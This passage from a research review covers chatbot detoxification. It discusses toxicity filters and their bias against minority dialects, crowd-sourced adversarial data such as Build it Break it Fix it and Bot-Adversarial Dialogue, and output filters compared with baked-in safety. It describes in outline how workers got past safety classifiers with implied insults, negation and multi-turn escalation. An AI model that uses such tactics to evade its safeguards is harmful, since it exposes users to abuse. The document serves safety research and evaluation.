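| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 22% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest training filter, and it takes far less computation because it doesn't require training a new model. Using both filters lowered the toxicity probability on harmless prompts to 0.01, and adding PPLM did not lower it further.

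Welbl and colleagues describe this as a 17-fold improvement on the previous best result, PPLM's 0.17. They took that figure from the earlier study, which used fewer tries, a different model and an older version of Perspective. The drop from 0.44 to 0.01 in their own experiments is better evidence, and is too large for any drift in the scores to explain.

### What human raters made of the results

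The DeepMind team then asked people to judge about 300 continuations from each model, including extra ones with high scores. At least three people read each continuation with its prompt and judged whether it added to the toxicity. They also rated the treated models as less toxic, and their ranking of the models generally matched Perspective's.

For the models with the strongest treatment, the raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, as one would expect when a model produces little toxic text.

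Many of the false alarms concerned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the untreated model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% after the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 of the "gay" continuations and judged 32% to be harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. Reducing the score further from there would mostly teach the model not to mention gay people.

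Human ratings were also less reliable than a single average suggests. The instructions didn't make clear to raters how to judge sarcasm, quotations of toxic text, neutral reports of crimes or rudeness towards Nazis, and raters often had too little context to decide. Agreement between them was only fair (0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which is typical for this kind of labelling.

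### Who pays for a cleaner model

Gehman and colleagues checked whether their methods for reducing toxicity harmed GPT-2 by measuring perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. Further training on non-toxic text raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 18.6, so it seemed to do the model little harm.

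Welbl and colleagues found a larger loss in performance from strict filtering. Their model with the strictest training filter predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters saw hardly any difference in grammar or clarity, so the damage would not be obvious from reading a few replies.

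The damage was also uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about actresses. It had predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, and filtering did the most harm to its predictions of sentences about Hispanic Americans. Its predictions also worsened more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the dialect of mostly white users. Even before filtering, only 0.07% of C4 documents were in African-American English.

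Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with other methods. They detoxified a mid-sized version of GPT-2 with further training, PPLM and GeDi, which steers the output with a second, smaller language model. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 when the tweets were in white-aligned English and by 4.3 when they mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

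Their test isolates dialect well because it used pairs of tweets with the same content, one in each dialect. Untreated GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African-American English version as on the other. At GeDi's strongest setting, the ratio approached 400. That setting is extreme, but the gap grew steadily as the researchers increased the method's strength.

The losses also showed in the text the models generated. Crowd workers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect, with those of plain GPT-2. They found the detoxified models less toxic but more likely to change the subject, especially when the prompt was in African-American English. A chatbot built on such a model would understand some users less well and give them more off-topic answers.

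Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to labelled data that lead classifiers to treat minority dialects and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity, as happened with Perspective. Every method in the study uses such labels at some stage. Better labels should therefore reduce the harm, but a new steering method that learns from the existing labels probably won't.

Perplexity can also hide this kind of bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter passes every text at least a share ε of the time, it can't raise the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by more than

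−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the text in tokens. Take a filter that blocks 99% of all texts about actresses. For a text of 100 tokens, ε is 0.01 and the loss rises by at most 0.046, or just over 1% of the model's usual loss on such sentences. The filter would have almost silenced the model on the subject, yet the metric would barely move.

More encouragingly, although Perspective rated the filtered model's continuations of African-American tweets as toxic more often than its continuations of white-aligned ones, their human raters found no clear difference between the dialects. Filtering had weakened the model's command of the African-American dialect, but the raters judged that it had reduced toxicity for both.

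### How developers filter training text now

Developers still filter, but many say little about how. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found toxicity classifiers in the reports on Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and the open model OLMo. Ten reports, including those on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention filtering for harmful content, though the companies may still have done it. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that developers' attention has moved to post-training, the steps taken after pre-training to make the model behave as its developer wants.

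*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes how Beam's developers removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material, duplicates and sensitive personal data from the training text. Otherwise, they relied on post-training. They trained one copy of the model for safety and another for ability, then trained the final model to imitate both. They plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

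*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model built in Switzerland, gives much more detail. The developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and dropped the 5% of web documents with the highest scores in each. A fixed share is simple, but it ignores how much toxic text each language contains. The training data covers 1,811 languages, so most get no toxicity filter. The developers also exempted several collections, including two that another classifier had selected for educational value, because they considered that selection strict enough.

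Filters for quality do not reliably remove toxicity. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one that keeps web pages resembling Wikipedia. It removed 15% of the sentences in their sample but left about 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. Deleting the same share of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones. Filters for educational value may do better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) cites work linking them to lower toxicity. It also notes that most developers still rely on simple rules, such as lists of websites and swearwords, which remove only a little harmful text.

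The bias that researchers described in 2021 also persists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four common filters on web text and examined about 73,000 sentences flagged by at least one. A widely used list of sexual words accounted for 77% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people, but 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. Some of this reflects real pornography, since in the 2025 study "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

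Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. The true rate of mistakes is probably lower, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed with guard models the team also tested, and two students can't represent everyone the text might hurt.

Some recent work filters training data for reasons other than reducing toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a word list to remove about 8% of pre-training documents in order to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of its models. Such a filter can fully achieve its purpose without making a model's output less toxic.

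### A case for leaving toxic text in

Researchers now disagree about whether developers should remove toxic text from training data at all. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of billion-parameter models on C4 plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, the message board whose users organised the attack on Tay. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that any change in the models would come from the 4chan text.

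As expected, the 4chan text made the model more toxic before post-training. With 10% of it in the training mix, average toxicity on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 0 to 100. Li and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better of two replies. After this, the model trained with 4chan text scored 13.0, compared with 29.7 for the model trained only on clean text. With ordinary fine-tuning the gap was small, 25.8 compared with 28.0. The benefit levelled off or shrank once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the mix.

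The proposed explanation is that a model needs enough examples of toxic language to represent it separately from everything else. If it has seen very little, its internal representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other subjects, so training that suppresses toxicity also disturbs them. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the network's internal numbers recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in the models that had seen 4chan.

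This is consistent with the DeepMind results, because Welbl and colleagues measured models before any post-training. At that stage, models trained on cleaner text were less toxic in both studies. For a chatbot, toxicity after post-training matters more, since companies rarely release a model without it. The evidence is limited to small models, one source of toxic text and Perspective's scores. If someone later undoes the post-training, the model trained partly on 4chan is the more toxic one.

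### Whether anyone still reports the benchmark

Developers used to publish RealToxicityPrompts results for new models. *GLM-130B* (2022), for example, reported that its Chinese-English model was less toxic than GPT-3 at every level of prompt toxicity. It is unclear how many developers still do this for their latest models, but researchers still use the benchmark. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of toxicity research but notes that it covers only English. A multilingual successor, PolygloToxicityPrompts, has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages.

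Researchers now tend to use only the hardest prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (February 2026) used the 1,199 prompts marked as challenging, because toxicity on the others was already low. The models it tested still included a version of GPT-2. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) applied 1,200 toxic prompts to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It ran them under three system prompts, one of which told the model to be toxic. Using system prompts brought the test closer to how developers set up chatbots.

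The results are becoming harder to compare. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) scored continuations with Detoxify instead of Perspective. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a "toxicity probability" but describes it as an average score over several outputs, which differs from the original measure of that name. *TriEval* (2026) drops Perspective because its scores change between versions, and uses another language model to judge the output. Once Perspective closes at the end of the year, nobody will be able to run the original test on a new model.

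### What completing sentences leaves out

RealToxicityPrompts measures how a model continues web text, and its results don't fully carry over to conversation. One reason is that Perspective scores the continuation without the prompt. In an example from DeepMind's instructions to raters, the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live". The ending "in nice houses" extends the insult and "in squalor" reverses it, but neither is toxic by itself. Agreement such as Tay's "i think i do" would pass the test for the same reason.

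The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a reply is useful to the person who asked. When Google tested GLaM, it gave empty continuations a toxicity score of 0, reasoning that a chatbot might refuse to respond. Under that scoring, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Even a very low toxicity score can mean many toxic replies when a chatbot has many users. DeepMind's best combined result of 0.01 on harmless prompts corresponds to at least 0.04% of continuations. At Tay's volume of 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, that is about 40 tweets that Perspective would classify as toxic, though people would disagree about many of them. On toxic prompts the same system scored 0.08, or at least 320 tweets at that volume. *GLaM* warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for most products.

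Users who want a toxic reply will also get one more often than these rates suggest. They can rephrase a request that fails, build up to it over several messages, or share a wording that works, as Tay's attackers did on 4chan. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts do not adapt to the model's replies, and they come from sentences written by people who were not trying to provoke a chatbot.

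## Collecting hostile conversations to train a safety classifier

Classifiers trained on ordinary comments are exposed to few messages from people deliberately trying to provoke a chatbot. In 2019, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) began asking crowd workers to attack their systems and used the results to train better safety classifiers.

### Why single comments are not enough

Many toxicity classifiers, like Perspective, learn from individual comments, such as those on Wikipedia's discussion pages, so they can miss abuse that depends on earlier messages. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is friendly unless it answers "Should I hurt myself?"

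Another weakness is that Wikipedia's editors weren't trying to get past a classifier. Many of their insults contain obviously rude words, so a classifier can score well on them by learning those words, but it then misses attackers who avoid them.

### Build it Break it Fix it

Dinan and colleagues started with a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the classifier would mark as safe but that the workers considered offensive, meaning not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers could earn up to five points per round, which had no cash value. They had two tries for each point and saw the classifier's result after every try. Once the team had 1,000 successful messages, it retrained the classifier on them and began another round. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original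 classifier and the newest one marked it as safe.

For comparison, the team collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the messages written to fool the classifier. Those messages relied more on negation, on figurative language such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and on world knowledge, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

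Workers scored an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. This is the best evidence that the method works, because each score comes from new attacks by people who could adapt. Having to beat two classifiers explains little of the decline, since fewer than 1% of messages got past the newer classifier but not the original.

On test messages from all three rounds, the final classifier had an unsafe F1 of 67.6, compared with 41.8 for one trained on the comparison messages. But it raised more false alarms on ordinary text. On Wikipedia comments, its precision was 71%, down from 85% for the original classifier, although its recall rose from 82% to 86%.

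The team then showed workers part of a conversation between two people and had them write an offensive next message, while the classifier still read only that message. Workers could now imply an insult without stating it. After one speaker mentioned a love of reading, for example, a worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count". The average score went back up to 2.89. The true increase may have been larger, because according to the paper's appendix, 77% of these messages got past both classifiers. With two tries per point, that rate should give a score of about 4.7.

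Dinan and colleagues trained classifiers on these replies with and without the preceding conversation. Context raised F1 on the unsafe class from 59.0 to 66.4 when the input marked where the context ended and the reply began. Without that marking, the gain was half as large. A much simpler classifier that averages word vectors did worse with context than without it.

### Attacking the chatbot itself

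All of this data came from people writing to other people. Chatbots make mistakes of their own, such as agreeing with whatever a user says. So in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked workers to try to get a chatbot to say something unsafe. They called the resulting dataset Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

Each conversation had 14 messages, and the worker went first. After every reply from the chatbot, the worker estimated how many people would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or more than half. Three other annotators then checked the labels. The workers talked to ten chatbots, some with safety filters and one set to a hostile style.

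The full dataset has 5,784 dialogues and 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive. The often-quoted figures of 5,000 dialogues and 70,000 messages cover only the training set. Workers wrote about two-thirds of the offensive messages, and chatbots wrote the rest. The chatbot gave at least one offensive reply in 79% of the dialogues.

### How to get useful attacks from crowd workers

Many workers began with profanity, which added little because classifiers already caught it. The team rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions on sensitive subjects instead. After adjusting for differences between chatbots and in workers' experience, the team estimated that the new instructions doubled the odds of a worker marking a reply as unsafe. The instructions also made the workers' own messages less offensive. However, the odds that later annotators would judge a reply unsafe rose by only about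 a fifth, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from workers marking replies as unsafe more readily.

Workers got better with practice, and each additional task raised their odds of getting a confirmed unsafe reply by about 4%. Workers who returned for more tasks had also done better than others on their first one, so allowing repeat work kept the most effective attackers.

Within a conversation, the odds rose by about 15% with each message, or roughly fivefold between the chatbot's first reply and its last. Xu and colleagues believe that workers were discovering the particular chatbot's weak points. The growing amount of hostile text in the chatbot's context may also have contributed. Both explanations are reasons to collect long conversations. A study of real chats, *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026), provides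 another. It found that insults and threats build up over a session, whereas attempts to override a model's rules are most common in the first message.

The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but to only 12.9% of safe ones. The offensive messages were mainly hate speech, personal attacks and less explicit insults, and most contained no profanity, so these rates do not necessarily contradict the advice to ask questions instead of swearing. Safe questions that get unsafe answers are also especially valuable as training data, because a filter on the user's messages would not stop them.

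A classifier trained on attacks from repeat workers may learn the habits of a few dozen people. This risk is clearest in a larger collection from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It contains 38,961 attacks from 324 US workers, but about 50 of those workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Workers also saw two replies at each turn and chose the more harmful one. This gave them twice as many chances to find a bad reply and recorded which was worse, which is useful for training a model towards better replies.

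### How much the new data and the context helped

Xu and colleagues trained classifiers of the same size with and without the new dialogues. The earlier data in the table consists of the Wikipedia comments and the single messages that Dinan and colleagues collected.

| Training data | Unsafe F1 on hostile dialogues | Unsafe F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier data | 60.7 | 84.8 |
| Earlier data and hostile dialogues, last message only | 78.3 | 83.3 |
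| Earlier data and hostile dialogues, with context | 80.8 | 83.3 |

Neither a smaller model (61.0) nor one given extra machine-labelled text (61.5) did much better than the model in the first row. These scores are worse than they look, because 36% of the test messages were unsafe and a classifier that flagged every message would have scored 53. The classifier from Build it Break it Fix it that used context scored 48.

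The new dialogues account for 17.6 points of the improvement and context for only 2.5, so a developer who can add only one should collect hostile dialogues. The 2.5 points may understate how much context helps with a chatbot's replies, because the score combines both speakers and workers wrote most of the offensive messages. A classifier can detect a slur without context, but it needs context to detect a chatbot's agreement with one. Adding context gained 7.4 points in the last round of Build it Break it Fix it, where every offensive message had already got past a classifier that wasn't given the context.

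Most of the benefit of including earlier messages came from the one just before the message being judged. On the data used for tuning, unsafe F1 was 76.6 with no context, 80.0 with one earlier message and 80.6 with three. Going back five messages gave no further gain. The classifier also needs the same kind of input in use as in training. One trained on single messages dropped to 66.5 when it was given three earlier messages.

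Developers now routinely train on whole conversations. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model, lists about 328,000 training examples, nearly half of them conversations. Long inputs require more computation, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) explores training guard models on compressed versions of conversations instead.

### Whether the gains carry over to other conversations

The test dialogues came from the same collection as the training dialogues, with the same task and many of the same chatbots. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only their classifier, of those compared, had trained on such data. Filtering a chatbot's replies with the classifier also made them safer, but that test drew on the same collection.

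*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that provides a more independent test. The organisers gave entrants three sets of training dialogues: Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the context round of Build it Break it Fix it, and a set for teaching chatbots to respond constructively to problematic messages. They translated all three from English into seven other languages and took the test dialogues from other sources.

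The competition scored entries by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe reply gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best entry reached 0.965 on the multilingual test, compared with 0.810 for a small version of Meta's Llama Guard. The winning team didn't describe its method, but the names of its submissions suggest it fine-tuned language models on the competition's data. If so, hostile dialogues are probably useful for training classifiers outside the setting where they were collected, although we can't tell from this result how much each dataset contributed. The competition's definition of unsafe covered crimes, weapons and suicide as well as hate.

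The classifiers failed on a second test, which measured how well they detected replies that broke the customs or laws of particular places. The winning entry scored 0.483 and Llama Guard 0.513, so neither did meaningfully better than guessing. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the entrants' models lose knowledge about cultures. Llama Guard's score gives little reason to think it had such knowledge to begin with. The labels may also be part of the problem, since GPT-4o produced them and only one person checked them.

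The organisers found that a cheaper model had mistranslated some test replies in ways that affected whether they were safe, so they retranslated the test data with a stronger one. They appear to have left the training data unchanged.

Crowd workers also behave differently from ordinary users. More than half of the workers' messages in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue were offensive. Zeng and colleagues examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a site where people compare chatbots, and estimated that users mistreated the assistant in only 0.9% of their messages, counting both insults and pressure to break its rules. Scores on Meta's test set therefore can't predict how often a classifier would interrupt ordinary users.

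Zeng and colleagues also show that a message can contain hostile content without being hostile towards the chatbot. They checked 223 messages that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the hostile phrases on their own list. Only 8.1% were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked it to write something toxic. A chatbot might answer an insult by setting a boundary, but it should refuse to write a racist joke. A classifier that labels both messages "unsafe" doesn't give the chatbot enough information to respond appropriately.

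*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) draws on 609 dialogues between real users and Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot that failed publicly in 2021. The dialogues come from screenshots that users posted on a fan forum, and three native Korean speakers labelled them. Users tried to provoke hate speech, extract personal information and "tame" the chatbot into sexual compliance. GPT-4 identified the user's purpose correctly in only 38% of the dialogues. It labelled many casual chats as tests and often mistook attempts to elicit hateful opinions for technical testing. The sample is skewed towards conversations that users thought worth sharing, but it includes tactics that paid workers might not think of.

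### Whose judgement the labels record

The workers and annotators for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue were English speakers in the United States. Xu and colleagues call this viewpoint narrow and say that relying on agreement among annotators may miss what offends minorities. Even within this group, when annotators sorted the messages into types of offence, their agreement on whether a message was offensive was only 0.53 out of 1.

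One way to handle disagreement among raters is to keep every rating instead of reducing them to a single label. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, from raters who differ in age, gender, ethnicity and country, so researchers can see which groups find a reply unsafe. But collecting this many ratings is expensive, and 1,340 conversations are few for training a classifier. It is still unclear how many raters each conversation needs.

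Another approach is to let people in each country decide what counts as harmful. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did this in late 2024, when it brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), participants flagged 2,209 replies, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted replies, which suggests weaker safeguards than in English, though some participants may have been more fluent in their own language. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked well at drawing out biased replies.

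IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the successes took a single message. This is weak evidence against the value of long conversations, because the scoring encouraged short attacks so that the organisers could reuse them in automated tests. Participants also had instructions to act as ordinary users, so the results are more informative about everyday bias than about deliberate abuse. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the next edition had participants from 14 countries but tested for leaks of confidential data instead.

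### Limiting harm to the people involved

Collecting this data means paying people to write abuse and read the replies. Ganguli and colleagues consulted specialists in online safety, warned workers about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. In surveys and informal feedback, workers said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant distress. However, people who found the work upsetting were free to stop and may have been less likely to respond.

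Some newer projects don't require people to write hostile messages. The annotators for *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) only mark which parts of existing conversations show that something went wrong, though they still have to read harmful text. For *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a dataset of replies to hate speech in five European languages, researchers prompted a language model to play the hateful speaker. However, a model may not invent the coded language and new tactics that real attackers use.

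Researchers can also write abusive messages once and reuse them. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran scripted conversations in English and Chinese with eight current models to measure whether they kept helping. In most of the conversations, a user asks for help with a harmless task and becomes more abusive over five messages. Across the 384 escalating conversations, no assistant ended the exchange outright in the first three turns, but 4 conversations ended this way at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. The messages also became harsher, so the length of the conversation may not explain the increase. Fixed scripts make models easy to compare, but they can't be adapted mid-conversation when an attack fails, whereas Meta's crowd workers could change tactics.

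## Choosing between an output filter and safety trained into the chatbot

A developer with a good safety classifier can run it alongside the chatbot to check every message, or use it to shape the training data so that the chatbot gives safe replies unaided. In the study that produced Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Xu and colleagues compared both approaches on Meta's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, BlenderBot. Meta had pre-trained it on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit discussions and fine-tuned it on politer conversations between crowd workers.

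### What each option involves

In a two-stage system, a classifier checks each user message and each draft reply. If it flags either, the program sends a substitute reply. Meta mostly used a non sequitur that suggested talking about one of 1,087 harmless topics, chosen at random. When a user mentioned making fun of old people, the system suggested talking about the musician Gary Numan, while BlenderBot without a filter agreed that old people are gross. The substitute becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot can continue from it.

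Topic avoidance works the same way, but its classifier looks for sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues trained one on Reddit forums about politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. It does a different job from a safety classifier, which flagged only 9.6% of messages in test conversations on these subjects.

Developers who don't want a filter at run time can clean the training data instead. Xu and colleagues tried this on smaller models with 400 million parameters. One method removed every example in which the classifier flagged the reply or the text before it. Another removed everything by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. Cleaning by message worked better, even though it discarded only 30% of the data and cleaning by author discarded 70%. It cut the share of the model's replies that a classifier flagged from 15.9% to 5.8%, compared with 11.1%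 for cleaning by author. This is probably because many people who are usually civil occasionally write something toxic, and the author rule keeps those posts.

A model trained only on clean text has little chance to learn how to answer abuse, and BlenderBot often copies what the user says. Microsoft's DialoGPT, whose developers had left offensive Reddit forums out of its training data, gave safe replies in only 52.8% of Meta's hostile test dialogues, compared with 55.0% for BlenderBot without a safeguard. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, found a similar problem in a chatbot trained on Reddit text without abusive messages. 44% of its replies to sexual harassment could be taken as flirting.

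Baked-in safety keeps the hostile messages in the training data but changes the replies. Whenever the classifier flags the reply in a training example or the message before it, the developer replaces the reply with a non sequitur. The chatbot learns when to change the subject, and the classifier is not used after training.

The developer also chooses how often these altered examples appear in training. When Xu and colleagues raised the examples' weight from 0.1 to 1.5, the share of flagged replies in Reddit conversations fell from 7.5% to 0.9%. But the chatbot changed the subject in 66.1% of those conversations, up from 0.2%. It still hardly ever changed the subject in friendly conversations.

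Word blocking acts while the chatbot is writing a reply. BlenderBot keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step, and blocking discards any that contain a listed word or phrase. This removed the listed words from its output, but a classifier still flagged 9.1% of replies with one list and 7.9% with another, compared with 10.0% without blocking. As with the banned-word list for GPT-2, the model could be offensive without using any listed word.

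Style control resembles the control tokens that Gehman and colleagues tried. The developer labels training conversations with styles such as "calm" or "hostile", then requests a style when the chatbot runs. In a smaller model, the calm style cut flagged replies to Reddit conversations from 16.1% to 3.8%. It didn't help against deliberate attacks, where human judges considered 60.0% of replies safe with the calm style and 62.2% with no set style. The hostile style lowered the share of safe replies to 21.1%.

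### Results on hostile dialogues

For the main test, Xu and colleagues cut off 180 hostile dialogues partway and had every system write the next reply. These dialogues had been kept out of the training data. Three people judged whether each reply was safe, and the OK rate is the share of replies judged safe.

Crowd workers judged engagingness separately, using ordinary conversations. They read one conversation with each of two chatbots and chose the chatbot they would prefer to talk to for a long time. A score of 50% in the table means a tie with unprotected BlenderBot.

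| System | OK rate | Preferred to unprotected BlenderBot | Non sequiturs in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 55.0% | – | – |
| Topic avoidance alone | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Baked-in safety, standard classifier | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| Baked-in safety, classifier with extra machine-labelled text | 78.3% | 49% | 0.5% |
| Two-stage, standard classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Two-stage, standard classifier and topic avoidance | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
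| Two-stage, classifier trained on hostile dialogues | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same with topic avoidance | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Both approaches made BlenderBot much safer, but the filter did better. The fairest comparison uses the same classifier for both. The standard classifier gave an OK rate of 87.2% as a filter and 75.6% when baked in. For the classifier trained with extra machine-labelled text, the gap was smaller, 83.9% against 78.3%, or ten replies out of 180. Xu and colleagues did not bake in the classifier trained on hostile dialogues, so that classifier's lead as a filter over the baked-in systems reflects better training data as well as a different method.

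Results from the data collection also favour the filter. When workers attacked the chatbots live, 9.9% of the replies that got past the standard filter were offensive, compared with 19.3% from the chatbot trained using the same classifier. With the other classifier, the figures were 10.9% and 24.2%. Xu and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank systems, because the workers' skill and experience varied. But the gaps are large, and each percentage is based on more than 5,000 replies.

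The 94.4% figure is probably too favourable. The test dialogues came from attacks on six chatbots, including both baked-in versions and the standard filter. None of the six used the classifier trained on hostile dialogues, so nobody had yet been able to look for its weak points.

Topic avoidance alone was the only safeguard in the table that made BlenderBot significantly less engaging, losing to the unprotected version by 37 to 63. The system that combined topic avoidance with the standard classifier changed the subject just as often but tied with the unprotected version, so frequent changes of subject do not seem to explain the loss. Xu and colleagues could not explain the result, which may be due to chance. They compared seven filtered systems with the unprotected version at the 5% significance level, which gives about a 30% chance of at least one false difference even if all seven are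 just as engaging as that version.

Engagingness scores from friendly conversations are also weak evidence of how the chatbot comes across to users whose harmless messages set off the filter. A user who mentions being gay may well be insulted if the chatbot responds by offering to talk about paddleboarding.

### How much safety 96.6% represents

The best OK rate corresponds to 174 safe replies out of 180. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93% to 98.5%. The same classifier without topic avoidance gave 170 safe replies, with an interval of about 90% to 97%. Both systems answered the same dialogues, so we can also compare them directly. Even if topic avoidance made four unsafe replies safe and no safe replies unsafe, a four-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The test therefore can't show that topic avoidance made this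 system safer, but topic avoidance did raise the rate of non sequiturs in ordinary chat from 0.3% to 4.8%.

If a service received 100,000 hostile messages a day, a failure rate of 3.4% would mean 3,400 unsafe replies, with a confidence interval of about 1,500 to 7,000. Many would be mild. Of the six unsafe replies in the test, the judges thought four would bother fewer than 10% of people and one would bother more than half. A rate of one in 180 would mean more than 500 seriously offensive replies a day, but this estimate is based on a single reply and could be far too high or too low.

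Some unsafe replies contain no words that a word list could catch. One user asked whether the chatbot would kill another person if no one could see. The system with the classifier trained on hostile dialogues answered, "That's a tough question. I don't know if I could do it." The same words would be harmless in reply to a question about running a marathon. The classifier had the question in its input and still let the answer through, so a classifier can misjudge a reply even when it is given the context.

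### What to say when the filter fires

Meta's results only weakly support using non sequiturs. With baked-in safety, the chatbot trained to change the subject did about as well as unprotected BlenderBot, while one trained to say "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" lost to it 40 to 60. Xu and colleagues concluded that non sequiturs are more engaging because they start new conversations. But the chatbot trained on them used none in the conversations crowd workers compared, so something else must explain its score.

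Cercas Curry and Rieser tested replies to abuse more directly. They condensed the abuse in a collection of 600,000 customer conversations into 109 typical messages, nearly all sexual, and sent these to systems including Alexa, Siri and several chatbots. Crowd workers rated the replies by whether they would be acceptable in a workplace. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusal scored highest at 0.48, followed by no answer at 0.45. Telling the user off scored 0.42 and deliberately changing the subject 0.41. Flirting with the user and insulting them back each scored 0.34. These averages are close, and individual ratings varied widely.

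Raters' preferences also depended on the kind of abuse and on their age. After sexual demands, they preferred an evasive answer to a refusal. Raters aged 45 and over considered jokes the least acceptable response, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second. A single canned reply will therefore suit some users and kinds of abuse better than others.

The raters were judging other people's conversations, and people who take part in a conversation may react differently. Xu and colleagues review two experiments in which participants were told to abuse a chatbot. Participants enjoyed it more, and felt less negative, when the chatbot gave an apologetic, emotional reply than when it avoided the subject or retaliated. Cercas Curry and Rieser object that people following instructions are not genuine abusers.

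*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) describes a chatbot built for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, and reports how often real users were offensive again after different replies to an offensive remark. Politely avoiding the subject while addressing the user by name worked best, ahead of asking why the user had said it, objecting before changing the subject, or showing empathy.

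These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A reply can seem appropriate to an observer without stopping the abuse, and *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cautions that a strategy with a low re-offence rate may still be inadequate. Changing the subject, for instance, gives no sign that the chatbot disagrees with a racist remark. For a chatbot that posts in public, as Tay did, showing disagreement may matter more than getting one user to stop. Xu and colleagues suggest that future chatbots should learn several kinds of response and choose among them according to the offence.

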